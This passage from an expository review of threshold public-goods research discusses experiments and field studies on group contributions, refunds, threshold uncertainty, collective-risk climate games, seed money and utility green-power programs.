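The reshuffled groups bought at least three units in 38 of 79 rounds (48%), compared with 56% for the fixed groups. Bagnoli and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. The reshuffled sessions lasted only six to eight rounds, and players had extra time to think while the experimenters rearranged the groups. Incomes and valuations differed too.

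Three of the fixed groups had the same mix of incomes and valuations as the reshuffled ones. They succeeded in 67% of rounds, both overall (30 of 45) and across their first eight rounds (16 of 24). This suggests that staying together helped, but three groups are too few for us to be confident.

Keeping the same group together can also be a disadvantage. In one fixed group, a member began offering almost his full value for the first unit and nothing for the second. The group bought the second unit in only one of its remaining rounds. Reshuffling would have spread the effect of his offers across different groups.

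### Where groups end up

In the worked game, a total of exactly 50 is normally stable, and if the total is slightly too high or too low, somebody has a reason to correct it. But players adjust at the same time, so they can overcorrect. If a group raises 54 and all ten players cut back by half a token, the total falls to 49 and they lose the good. If it raises 48 and everyone adds half a token, they waste 3 tokens.

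Without a refund, a player whose group is far short of the threshold does best to give nothing, and each person who stops giving widens the gap for everyone else. Contributions can therefore gradually fall to zero even though all the group's members would prefer to fund the good.

People seem to think about later rounds when deciding what to give. In *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups* (Park, Sestito and colleagues, 2019), 25 people played a series of 15-round games in a brain scanner. In each round, a player could keep one unit of money or give it to their group of five. If enough members gave (two in some games, four in others), everyone received 2 units. The players didn't know that a computer program made the other members' choices.

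In a single round, a selfish player should give only if the chance of being pivotal is better than even. If the four other members each give with the same probability, independently of one another, that chance never exceeds 42%, whether the group needs two contributors or four. Yet people gave, and they gave more often when the group needed four. The model that best fitted their choices combined what a player expected to gain in the current round, with an average weight of 65%, and what the group could still earn in the remaining rounds. Those future earnings matter less as the end approaches.

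Contributions fell faster over the 15 rounds in the version that needed four contributors. Because the partners were computerized, we can't infer from the experiment how often real groups would succeed, but it supports the idea that people give partly to keep a group cooperating.

Concern for later rounds can also break up a working arrangement. Suppose the worked game has a refund, contributions total exactly 50, and one player gives 7 tokens and gains only 0.5 per round. In a single round, that player does better by giving the 7 tokens than by refusing. With many rounds to go, the player could cut back to 5 tokens and wait for the others to make up the missing 2. The player would lose 0.5 in each failed round, but would gain an extra 2 in each round after the others gave in.

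Someone who gives an equal share of 5 has less reason to hold out, since they would lose 2.5 in each failed round. An equal split is therefore more stable than an unequal one, because nobody can hold out cheaply. Members of the fixed groups that could buy several units seemed to go through a phase of testing one another. The groups' average gain per round was about 80 tokens in the first five rounds, 74 in the middle five and 79 in the last five.

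### Why people don't simply split the cost

Alberti and Cartwright ask why groups often fail to settle on an equal split, although it is easy to think of and repeated play gives them many chances to do so. They cite an experiment by Croson and Marks in which even recommending an equal split made no difference to groups of identical players, and raised the provision rate of unequal groups only from 48% to 57%.

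Alberti and Cartwright's answer relies on a strict definition of what a group should recommend to its members. Everybody must be worse off if anyone departs from the recommendation. An equal split fails this test in the standard game, because a player who gives one token too many loses it but leaves the others no worse off. Alberti and Cartwright prove that no recommendation passes.

The rules were then changed so that an equal split would pass. Each member writes down what every member should contribute, and the group gets the good only if all the lists are identical and the contributions on each add up to at least the threshold. Residents of an apartment building are in a similar position when a repair needs unanimous consent.

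In the experiment, once groups had enough experience, those that needed full agreement succeeded more often than those playing the standard game, even though the task seems much harder when five people have to agree on five numbers without talking. Writing lists without having to agree on them made no difference. Under the agreement rule, players know that nobody else will make up the difference if they contribute less, and that nobody can take advantage of their willingness to pay.

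### Twenty rounds in unequal pairs

An equal split is less obviously right when some people have more money than others. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, with 558 people playing in pairs. Each pair played 20 rounds without a refund and saw both contributions after every round. Everyone then switched roles and played another 20 rounds with a new partner.

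In some pairs, one person had two or three times as much money as the other. In others, both had the same amount, but one person's contributions counted two or three times as much towards the threshold. The threshold was always the level the pair would reach if each person gave half of their endowment.

Suppose the richer player has 40 tokens, the poorer has 20, and the threshold is 30. They could divide it fairly in at least three ways:

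| What they make equal | Richer gives | Poorer gives | Richer has left | Poorer has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of endowment given | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Number of tokens given | 15 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Tokens left over | 25 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Even with only the first two rules, players can miss the threshold or overshoot it. If the richer player follows equal amounts and the poorer player follows equal shares, they give 15 and 10 tokens and fall 5 short. If each follows the rule that favors the other, they give 20 and 15 and waste 5.

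Pairs with equal endowments reached the threshold about 90% of the time, whether or not their contributions were equally productive. Pairs with unequal endowments reached it less often, although they improved over the 20 rounds. Their results were similar whether one person had twice or three times as much as the other. This may be because people have different rules in mind, and a 2:1 difference is enough to make those rules conflict.

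When asked afterwards, most people thought it fairest for both players to give the same share of their endowment. But only about a quarter of the pairs with unequal endowments did this. Others gave equal amounts, settled somewhere in between or gave nothing. On average, the richer players gave more tokens than the poorer ones but a smaller share of what they had.

Most failures in these pairs happened because the richer player gave less than half, or because both did. The poorer player alone was responsible in only a small minority. When just one player had given less than half, that player tended to give more in the next round, which helps explain how pairs gradually found a workable division. A few players cut their contribution after the pair had succeeded. Wang and colleagues think these players probably expected their partner to make up the difference.

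When one player was more productive than the other, pairs favored fairness over efficiency, and both players tended to give half their tokens. Suppose each player has 20 tokens, the threshold is 30, and the first player's tokens count double. The first player could meet the threshold alone by giving 15 tokens. If both players give 10, they sacrifice equally and still meet the threshold, but they use 5 more tokens in total.

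Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the results with a standard model of learning, in which choices that earn more than average become more common. When all contributions were equally common at the start, the model predicted that pairs with equal endowments and productivity, and pairs with unequal endowments, would end up giving nothing. When they started the model from people's actual first-round choices, it predicted the most common final outcome in all five versions of the game.

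The model could predict the later rounds correctly only after the researchers had observed the first, so it isn't much help for knowing in advance how a group will do. It does suggest that a group's ideas about fairness can determine its outcome before anyone has learned from the payoffs.

### One target over ten rounds

When contributions add up over several rounds toward one target, players have to decide when to give as well as how much. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the best-known game of this kind in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players start with €40 each and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. The target is €120, half the group's money, so an equal share is €20 per player, or €2 per round.

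If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps whatever they haven't contributed. If it doesn't, they all lose that money with a known probability. No one gets their contributions back.

Early contributions make later ones more attractive, because money already given is gone whether or not the group reaches the threshold. Suppose each player starts with €40 and, if the group fails, has a 50% risk of losing whatever they have left. At the start, a player who gives €20 to a successful group keeps €20, which is also the average a player keeps in a group that gives nothing. Once everyone has given €10, each player has €30 left. Giving another €10 to reach the threshold then leaves €20 for certain, while letting the group fail leaves an average of €15.

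But this also gives people a reason to let others go first. A player who gives nothing for five rounds can still contribute an equal share by giving €4 in each of the last five. After a sixth round of giving nothing, that player can contribute at most €16, so the other five have to raise at least €104, which is €4 more than their combined equal shares. Waiting this long is a form of free-riding because the player can no longer pay a full share, and the others have to either cover the gap or risk their savings.

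Holding back can backfire, because the player who has held back has the most to lose. If the group misses the threshold and the risk of loss is 90%, a player with €40 left loses €36 on average, and a player with €20 left loses €18. The others could refuse to contribute and hope that the free-rider gives in.

The end of the game can turn into a game of Chicken. Suppose the group is €4 short before the last round, the risk is 90%, and everyone has about €20 left. Anyone who pays the €4 keeps about €16 for certain, instead of having a 10% chance of keeping €20. Each of the six players would pay if nobody else was going to, but would rather someone else did.

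### Avoiding a loss instead of earning a reward

In the games described earlier, everyone receives the same reward when the group succeeds. In the collective-risk game, success protects what each player has left, so it is worth less to people who have given more. For someone deciding at the start how much to give in total, failure after giving nothing still leaves €40 multiplied by the chance of escaping the loss. This sets a limit on what a selfish player would pay for success. Here are the limits at the three risks that Milinski and colleagues tested, with ten groups at each:

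| Risk of loss | Kept if all give €20 | Average kept if all give €0 | Most a player would pay | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €36 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €4 | 0 of 10 |

At a 90% risk, four players could reach the target by giving no more than €36 each, so up to two could free-ride. At 50%, the group can succeed in equilibrium only if all six give exactly €20, and doing so gains them nothing on average. At 10%, selfish players would give at most €24 in total. The players were better off accepting that risk than meeting the target, so the missed targets were not a failure of cooperation.

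The result at 90% is more troubling. Half of the groups missed the target, mostly by a small margin, even though each player stood to keep five times as much if the group cooperated. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* calls a narrow miss the worst possible result, because the players have contributed nearly the full amount and still face the loss.

The experiment varied the size of the risk but had no version with an equivalent reward, so it doesn't show whether people try harder to avoid a loss than to earn a gain of the same size.

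### Can deadlines stop people from waiting?

Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, ran the game again with a 90% risk and amounts in pounds instead of euros. The 30 groups in the basic version put off contributing. Spreading the target evenly across rounds required £12 from each group per round, but average group contributions stayed below that until round 8. Most groups still reached the target, but at least nine missed it.

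Of the 180 players in this version, 65 gave less than £20 over the whole game. People who gave little in the first round tended to give little overall, and the other members gave more when their group contained more low contributors. One group succeeded with four low contributors because the remaining two gave £28 and £40. The player who gave £40 finished with nothing, so a wish to protect their own money can't explain that contribution.

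To discourage delay, Milinski and Innocenti added deadlines in two other versions, each with another 30 groups. A group had to raise 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the target by the end of rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. Whenever it fell short, every member lost money. The penalty was £1 each time in one version, and rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16 in the other. Meeting the deadlines cost a successful group nothing extra, since the contributions counted towards the final target.

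All four deadlines were met by only 9 of the 30 groups with constant penalties and 12 of the 30 with rising penalties. Contributions rose around some of the deadlines and then fell again. About the same proportion of groups reached the final target with deadlines as without them. The rising penalties may have prevented some groups from reaching the target, because missing all four deadlines cost each player £29 and left the group with too little money.

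Penalties like these fall on everyone, including people who have contributed on time. A player willing to let others fill the gap at the end can also do so before each deadline. In the version with rising penalties, 54% of those who gave at least an equal share (£20) gave more than that.

Milinski and Innocenti call everyone who gave less than £20 an "extortioner" and argue that these players forced the others to pay for them. The label is too strong for some of them, since it covers players who gave £18 as well as those who gave nothing. We can't tell from total contributions whether a player was holding out, misjudged the group's progress or expected it to fail. The researchers also spent the money in the shared account on planting trees whether or not the group succeeded, so some players may have given for the sake of the trees.

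Deadlines may be more useful when members have unequal endowments. In their review of earlier experiments, Wang and colleagues report that an intermediate target reduced the harm inequality did to cooperation in this kind of game. Richer and poorer players have to work out who should pay more, and an early target lets them see what the others contribute while they still have time to adjust.

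## When the threshold or others' values are unknown

Nearly all the groups described so far knew how much they had to raise. McBride's *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (2004) gives the example of residents who want a traffic signal at a local junction but don't know how many of them must ask before the city will install one. Even people who know the threshold may not know how much the others value the good. In either case, a player can't tell how far short of the threshold the others' contributions will fall.

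### What an extra token is worth

If players don't know the threshold, one more token can only raise the chance that the group reaches it. Without a refund, a token is worth giving if:

R × increase in the chance of provision > 1

If the threshold T is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b, each extra token raises the chance of provision by 1/(b − a) while total contributions are in that range. A player therefore gains on average by giving another token only if R is greater than b − a.

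If the threshold in the worked game without a refund is equally likely to lie anywhere between 45 and 55, each token inside that range raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. With a reward of 7.5, that increase is worth 0.75 tokens to the person who gives the token, so selfish players hold back. With a reward of 20, it is worth 2 tokens, so they keep giving until the total reaches 55.

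The token is also worth 0.75 to each of the other nine players, so inside the range the group is playing the linear game, with a marginal per capita return of R/(b − a).

The equilibrium totals depend on how wide the range is:

| Threshold | Reward of 7.5 | Reward of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 50 or 0 | 50 or 0 |
| 47 to 53 | 53 or 0 | 53 or 0 |
| 45 to 55 | 0 | 55 or 0 |
| 35 to 65 | 0 | 0 |

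A little uncertainty about the threshold raises the total that players contribute when they succeed in funding the good, because they want to be sure of reaching the threshold. Once the range of possible thresholds is wider than the reward, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes. The more valuable the good, the wider the range can be before this happens.

A refund makes the collapse in contributions less severe. With a reward of 7.5 and a threshold between 45 and 55, a group that has offered 45 tokens is certain to fail and get its money back, so offering slightly more costs almost nothing and might succeed. In the equilibrium where everyone offers the same amount, the group offers about 47.7 tokens in total and has a 27% chance of reaching the threshold.

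### Why wider uncertainty can bring in more contributors

McBride (2006), in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*, proved a similar result for all-or-nothing contributions. For many kinds of uncertainty, spreading out the possible thresholds raises equilibrium contributions if the good is valuable enough.

As with a known threshold, the chance of being pivotal has to be at least the cost of giving divided by the reward. If four people are giving, each of them is pivotal only if the threshold is exactly four. McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, works through examples with five players and equally likely thresholds. The largest number of contributors in equilibrium is:

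| Cost of giving as a share of the reward | Threshold is 3 | Threshold is 2, 3 or 4 | Threshold is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 15% | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the middle row, widening the range to three numbers leads a fourth person to contribute, because there is a 33% chance that the group needs four contributors and giving costs only 30% of the reward. Widening the range again lowers the chance of each number to 20%, which is less than the 30% cost, so nobody gives.

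McBride tested the prediction on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played about 30 rounds in groups of five, reshuffled each round, with one token to keep or give. The reward was 3 or 6 tokens. From round 8 onwards, the average number of contributors was:

| Possible thresholds | Reward of 3: predicted / observed | Reward of 6: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / 2.67 | 3 / 3.43 |
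| 2, 3 or 4 | not tested | 4 / 3.45 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0 / 2.30 | 5 / 3.56 |

Contributions moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly. The range changed partway through seven sessions, and in three of them contributions moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The figures for a reward of 3 come from a single session.

People weren't just maximizing their earnings. In the bottom row, a token has a 20% chance of completing the threshold whatever the others do. With a reward of 6, giving it returns 1.2 tokens on average, so giving is a dominant strategy, yet people kept their token 30% of the time. With a reward of 3, giving it returns 0.6 on average, less than the token is worth, yet people gave it half the time.

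Participants did consider, to some extent, whether their contributions were needed. McBride asked them to predict how many others would give and paid them for accuracy. The proportion who gave rose from just under half to about three quarters as the chance of being pivotal, implied by their predictions, increased relative to the cost of giving.

### An uncertain threshold for avoiding a loss

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups tried to avoid a loss, as in the collective-risk game of Milinski and colleagues, but players chose their contributions only once. Each of ten players could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each player, and if the group missed its threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, each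 player proposed a group total and made a non-binding pledge for their own contribution.

After the €0.05 return, an expensive chip costs its giver €0.95. Inside the range it lowers the risk of losing €15 by 1/(b − a), so it pays for itself only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on both sides of this line, with ten groups at each:

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups that made sure of success | People who gave at least what they pledged |
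|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of success. In the bottom three rows, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, and it was 7%. That is a sharp drop for such a small change in the range, and it occurs where the theory predicts. People in the bottom three rows still contributed something, as they do in linear games.

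Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter much less. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), which reports an earlier experiment, found that cooperation survived when people didn't know how much they would lose but collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. This makes sense for players who care about average earnings, because an uncertain loss with the same average as a known loss doesn't change the value of contributing a chip.

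### When the lowest contribution decides

A flood wall protects only as well as its lowest stretch, so neighbors who build their parts higher can't make up for a household that builds its part too low. Economists call this a weakest-link good. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) compared weakest-link goods with the usual kind, where contributions are added together.

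They used a version of Barrett and Dannenberg's game with 580 students in Vienna, again in groups of ten with 20 tokens each. In some groups, the total had to reach either 150 or an unknown number between 100 and 200. In others, every member had to give a minimum, which was either 15 or an unknown number between 10 and 20. Everyone played once without communicating or seeing the result. They then joined new groups and played again after exchanging proposals and non-binding pledges.

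Success in the uncertain versions depends partly on the luck of the draw, so Carlsson and colleagues calculated each group's chance of success from what its members gave. The averages were:

| What the group needed | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| A total of 150 | 30% | 60% |
| A total between 100 and 200 | 37% | 50% |
| At least 15 from everyone | 30% | 90% |
| At least 10 to 20 from everyone | 2% | 15% |

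When contributions were added together, uncertainty had no significant effect on what people gave or on their chance of success. A third version, with a range of 140 to 160, had a 74% chance of success with pledges. In the weakest-link game, uncertainty cut the chance of success from 90% to 15%, and even a narrow range of 14 to 16 cut it to 46%.

The average contribution in the weakest-link game hardly changed, so a small minority caused the failures. With a known threshold of 15, 99% of people gave at least 15 after pledging. With the wide range, 17% gave less than 15 and 5% gave nothing. If one person in 20 gives nothing, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one such person, and 40% of the groups were in fact certain to fail.

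Selfish players could have done much better. If the other nine players all give 15, the tenth saves €0.45 by giving 14 instead, but adds 1/11 to the risk of losing €15, which costs about €1.36 on average. Everyone giving the same amount is therefore an equilibrium at any level from 10 to 20. But a player who expects somebody to give only 10 has no reason to give more, and a range of possible thresholds gives players no single number to expect.

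Pledges improved the average chance of success under both rules. Many people pledged more than they had given in the first round, and average contributions didn't differ significantly from pledges. In the weakest-link game with a known threshold, everyone who had given less than 15 in the first round pledged more in the second. The round with pledges always came second, so practice could have helped, although people hadn't learned anything about the result of the first round.

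### Why the two experiments disagree

Carlsson and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did so much harm in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment because players broke their pledges. The players may have learned not to trust one another during their five practice rounds. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Vienna uncertainty did no significant harm to groups that added their contributions together, even in the first round, when there were no pledges to break.

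The experiments also differed in the price of the expensive tokens, which was €0.50 in Vienna instead of €1. The lower price raises the dividing line from 15.8 to about 33. The range of 140 to 160 is therefore too wide for provision in the first experiment but narrow enough in the second, so the theory predicts the opposite results observed there.

The range of 100 to 200 is too wide in both experiments. Even at that range, an expensive token returned about €0.20 to its giver, so a generous person lost €0.30 by giving it in Vienna and €0.80 in the earlier experiment. The lower cost of giving in Vienna may account for some of the difference, but nobody has tested this by changing only that cost.

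### Uncertainty over ten rounds

Groups that contribute over several rounds can watch their total grow. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used Milinski and colleagues' ten-round game with dollars. They changed the penalty so that players in a group that missed the target were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money. Nine of the ten groups with a known threshold of $120 reached it. Three of the ten groups told only that the threshold was between $0 and $240 raised $120.

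But $120 is a harsh standard for the second set of groups. Players give up every dollar they contribute, and with such a wide range, a group maximizes its expected earnings by raising about $107. These groups averaged $101, which is close to that amount and well above the $11 that the researchers predicted for selfish players.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a narrower range of possible thresholds halfway through. A range of $84 to $156 made little difference, and four groups in ten reached $120. A range of $108 to $132 raised contributions significantly, and seven in ten reached $120.

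A larger experiment by the same researchers, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, suggests that the threshold share matters too. It had groups of five with 200 tokens between them, and 25 groups played each version:

| Threshold | Average threshold share | Groups that raised at least the average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 100% |
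| 50 to 150 | 50% | 80% |
| 150 | 75% | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 75% | 28% |

Uncertainty significantly reduced contributions only at the higher threshold. McBride describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport, in which more uncertainty could raise contributions when the average threshold was low but reduced them when it was high.

People may not even know how likely each threshold is, which economists call ambiguity. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, all the groups with a known threshold succeeded, and ambiguity did more harm than uncertainty with known odds. But Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf (2021), in *Steady steps versus sudden shifts*, found that cooperation stayed high even with an ambiguous threshold in a game where people tried to keep a shared problem, such as pollution, below the threshold. Students in Rondeau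 and colleagues' study also offered about as much when they didn't know the threshold as when they did, though a refund and a rebate protected them.

### Why people understate what a good is worth

Now suppose everyone knows the threshold but not what the good is worth to the others. Cara values the playground at 20. It costs 25, and there is a refund if the offers fall short. She doesn't know how much Ann and Ben care about it, so she thinks the gap they leave is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25:

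| Cara offers | Chance that it covers the gap | Her gain if it does | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

If Cara offered 20, the playground's full value to her, it would have the best chance of being built, but she would gain nothing from it. She does best by offering 10, half that value. If Ann and Ben offer 3.57 and 7.14, as they would if everyone paid the same fraction of their value, the group falls 4.29 short, which Cara would have paid if she had known it was needed.

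In *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, Barbieri and Malueg (2010) analyzed a game with a refund in which people know neither the threshold nor one another's values. They found conditions under which the game has only one equilibrium, whereas earlier models with private values and a known threshold generally had several. When all possible thresholds are equally likely, that equilibrium is inefficient, because different rules could make people better off even allowing for their incentive to hide their values.

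### Large groups

If an organizer charges people according to what they say a good is worth to them, those who value it highly have a reason to understate its value. Suppose the good costs 4 per person and is worth 10 to about half of a group of 1,000 and 2 to the rest. Charging 6 to people who say 10, and 2 to people who say 2, would roughly cover the cost if everyone answered truthfully. But someone who values the good at 10 can save 4 by saying 2, and one answer hardly affects whether the project goes ahead. To remove this incentive, the organizer could charge people who say 10 little more than 2, but that would raise only about half the money.

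Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a general result of this kind for groups that must agree unanimously on a yes-or-no decision. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, which may be negative, and these values are independent. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the group says yes when yes is the right answer falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the right answer.

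People can hold out because their agreement is needed. A government that can tax people doesn't need their agreement, but the organizer of a voluntary appeal can't make anyone pay more than they choose to. It also matters whether people's values are independent. If a good that is valuable to one person is probably valuable to the neighbors too, an organizer can learn something by comparing their answers.

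The example also depends on the cost growing with the group. If the cost stayed at 400 while the group grew from 100 people to 1,000, the organizer could charge everyone 0.40, and nobody would have a reason to lie. So the result is more worrying for a project whose cost rises with the number of people it serves than for one with a fixed cost, such as a lobbyist's salary.

### What happens when people know less about one another

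*The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment* (Marks and Croson, 1999) compared groups whose members knew one another's values with groups whose members had limited information about them. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they reached the threshold or how much they contributed.

This is consistent with Mailath and Postlewaite, whose result applies as groups become very large. In a small group, each person's offer has a good chance of deciding whether the threshold is met, so understating a value is riskier. Full information may also be less useful in practice than in theory, since players don't learn from it how the others will divide the cost. There could still be a modest effect even though the difference was not significant.

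Experimenters can't easily test the result for very large groups, but the group of 50 that Rondeau and colleagues studied didn't understate the good's value overall, even though its members knew nothing about one another's values.

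## Thresholds in real fundraising and field experiments

Lab experimenters know how much a group could contribute because they hand out the endowments, but fundraisers have to guess. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to groups of 500 Florida households and sought at most $2,700 from each group for a university. Every household had an income above $70,000, so a group's combined yearly income was at least $35 million, and the target was less than 0.01% of that. But households would consider giving far less than a year's income, and the organizers couldn't know how much. As a share of what households would consider giving, the threshold could have been anywhere from a few percent to far more than 100%.

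Donors also know little about how much other donors value a project. They can give to other causes, so a successful appeal may take money from another charity, which a study of a single appeal won't detect.

Organizers can also go ahead after missing a target, by finding another donor or making the project smaller, and donors who expect this have much less reason to help reach the target. In the worked game without a refund, a player whose 5 tokens decide the outcome finishes with 12.5 by giving them and 10 by keeping them. If the organizer would provide the good anyway with probability q, keeping the tokens earns 10 + 7.5q on average, so giving is better only if q is below one third.

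### Seed money and refunds in a university appeal

Seed money is money an organizer has raised before a public appeal opens. It lowers the amount still needed, so a $3,000 project with $2,000 of seed money has a remaining threshold of $1,000.

List and Lucking-Reiley tested seed money and refunds in an appeal for a new environmental policy center at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households that had given to charity before, and randomly divided them into six groups. Each group had its own $3,000 computer to fund. The letter stated how much seed money the center had. If a group missed its target, the center promised to refund donations in three of the groups, and in the other three it said it would spend them on other operating costs.

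| Seed money | Still needed | Refund | Households that gave | Average gift | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | No | 3.4% | $11.88 | $202 |
| 10% | $2,700 | Yes | 4.0% | $18.95 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | No | 6.6% | $24.39 | $805 |
| 33% | $2,000 | Yes | 6.2% | $27.84 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | No | 8.4% | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| 67% | $1,000 | Yes | 8.0% | $44.38 | $1,775 |

More seed money greatly increased both participation and gift size. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of households that gave rose from 3.7% to 8.2%, and the average gift rose from about $16 to $40. Donors gave more even though their group needed less. To reach the target, donors would have had to give about $146 each at the lowest level but only about $24 each at the highest, where both groups reached it.

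Participation was 6.1% with and without refunds, but refunds raised the average gift from $27 to $33 and total contributions by 21%. The effect on gift size was statistically significant when the researchers combined the three comparisons, but one $250 gift accounts for nearly half of the extra money. Without that gift, the groups with refunds would have given 11% more than the groups without them.

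A refund probably mattered less in Florida than in the laboratory, because the center would have put the money to some use even if the project failed. In the laboratory, contributors to a failed project usually get nothing for their money. The refund also never changed whether a group reached its target. Because the center had to return the checks from two groups, it kept only $1,775 from the groups with refunds, compared with $2,492 from those without.

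### Why seed money might work

In 1998 the economist James Andreoni proposed that seed money works by eliminating the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. If the organizer in the example game already has 43 of the 50 tokens, a single player can profitably contribute the remaining 7, so everyone giving nothing is no longer an equilibrium.

This doesn't fit the Florida results very well. Nobody gave more than $250, so even the largest seed left a gap bigger than any one donor seemed willing to cover. Contributions also rose gradually with the seed, whereas the theory predicts a jump from nothing to at least the full amount. And seed money had a similar effect in the groups with refunds, where people who gave alone would have got their money back.

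List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors may instead have taken the seed money as a sign that the center was worth supporting, or as a guide to how much to give. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of a lower threshold, because every increase in the seed also reduced the amount still needed. Another experiment could separate them by asking some donors for $1,000 towards a $3,000 computer with $2,000 of seed money, and others for $1,000 towards a $1,000 computer with none.

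An extra $1,700 of seed money per group brought in about $1,340 more in donations. It was worthwhile only if someone else provided it, so organizers who supply their own may not recover it.

### A second appeal by mail

Donazzan, Erkal and Koh, in *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods*, wrote to 24,000 households in Victoria, Australia, on behalf of a small telephone counseling charity. They asked each group of 2,000 households to fund a $2,000 training module for volunteers. Half of the groups had $1,000 of seed money. The results, by what the charity promised, were:

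| Promise | No seed money: households that gave / average gift | $1,000 of seed money: households that gave / average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither refund nor rebate | 0.28% / $30 | 0.83% / $26 |
| Refund only | 0.35% / $41 | 0.90% / $33 |
| Refund and rebate | 0.53% / $88 | 0.88% / $35 |

Seed money again brought in more donors, but this time the average gift didn't rise. A refund alone had no significant effect on participation or gift size. Adding a rebate seems to have raised gifts sharply when there was no seed money, but that result depends on five people who gave between $150 and $500. The other 16 donors in those groups gave an average of about $19.

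None of the twelve groups reached its target, although $1 from every household would have been enough. Donazzan and colleagues point out that the charity was not well known, and that the appeal came during the global financial crisis and soon after severe bushfires, when many people had already given to the survivors. After learning that their group had failed, a couple of donors each offered to pay the full threshold. If other households had expected someone to do this, they would have had less reason to give.

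In both appeals, seed money attracted more donors and a refund alone did not. The effect of seed money on gift size differed between the two, perhaps because it can make a charity look better but also make a large gift seem less necessary.

### A green-power offer to electricity customers

*The Private Provision of Public Goods* (Rose, Clark and colleagues, 1999) describes GreenChoice, a program that Niagara Mohawk, a power company in New York State, offered its customers in the 1990s. Customers could pay an extra $6 a month towards a provision point of $864,000, the equivalent of 12,000 households paying for a year. The money would plant 50,000 trees and build a renewable energy facility to serve 1,200 homes. The company promised refunds if it missed the target, and more renewable power or trees if it raised extra.

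Customers had to pay $6 a month or nothing, so someone who valued the program at $4 a month couldn't contribute that amount. The price was fixed because the program could not otherwise legally count as an electricity rate.

Other utilities had found that far fewer people signed up for green power than market research predicted. People may overstate what they would pay, or they may want the program but leave others to pay for it. Many may never hear about the program, whereas a survey describes it to every respondent. Rose and colleagues removed the last problem by phoning customers, describing GreenChoice and letting them sign up or decline during the call.

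Sign-up rates were much higher than in earlier voluntary-contribution programs without a provision point. But some of the increase may have come from the phone call, which required customers to listen to the offer and give an answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold and refund. A gap between stated and actual willingness to pay doesn't by itself measure free-riding either. To measure how much people overstate what they would pay, researchers would need to make the same offer by phone to two similar groups, as a real commitment to one and as a hypothetical question to the other.

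Rose and colleagues also ran a version of the offer with 100 students, who could each pay $3 of their $5 to join a group investment that paid out if at least 40 joined. Returns ranged from $0.50 to $5.50 across students, and only 40 students had a return above $3. If any of those 40 free-rode, the group could reach the threshold only if students who would at best break even joined. Some students did free-ride, but those with higher returns were more likely to join, and others seem to have joined out of generosity, which offset some of the free-riding.

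Niagara Mohawk ran into financial trouble, canceled most of the advertising and suspended the full program before it was complete, so the program did not establish whether the company could raise $864,000. Its brochure reached only about 3% of customers.

Two smaller programs with provision points did find enough customers. In Traverse City, Michigan, 200 customers agreed to pay an average of $7.58 a month for a windmill, and in Fort Collins, Colorado, enough signed up at about $10 a month to fund two turbines. Both projects were local and easy to publicize, so their success may be due as much to publicity as to the threshold.

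### Matching grants and a provision point in Ghana

In *Community Involvement in Public Goods Provision*, Walker (2011) compared a provision point with matching grants in four villages in southern Ghana. Each village chose a project, such as repairing a school or building a maternity ward. About 600 people took part in a household survey, and five times during 2009 they received cash for their time and a private invitation to donate.

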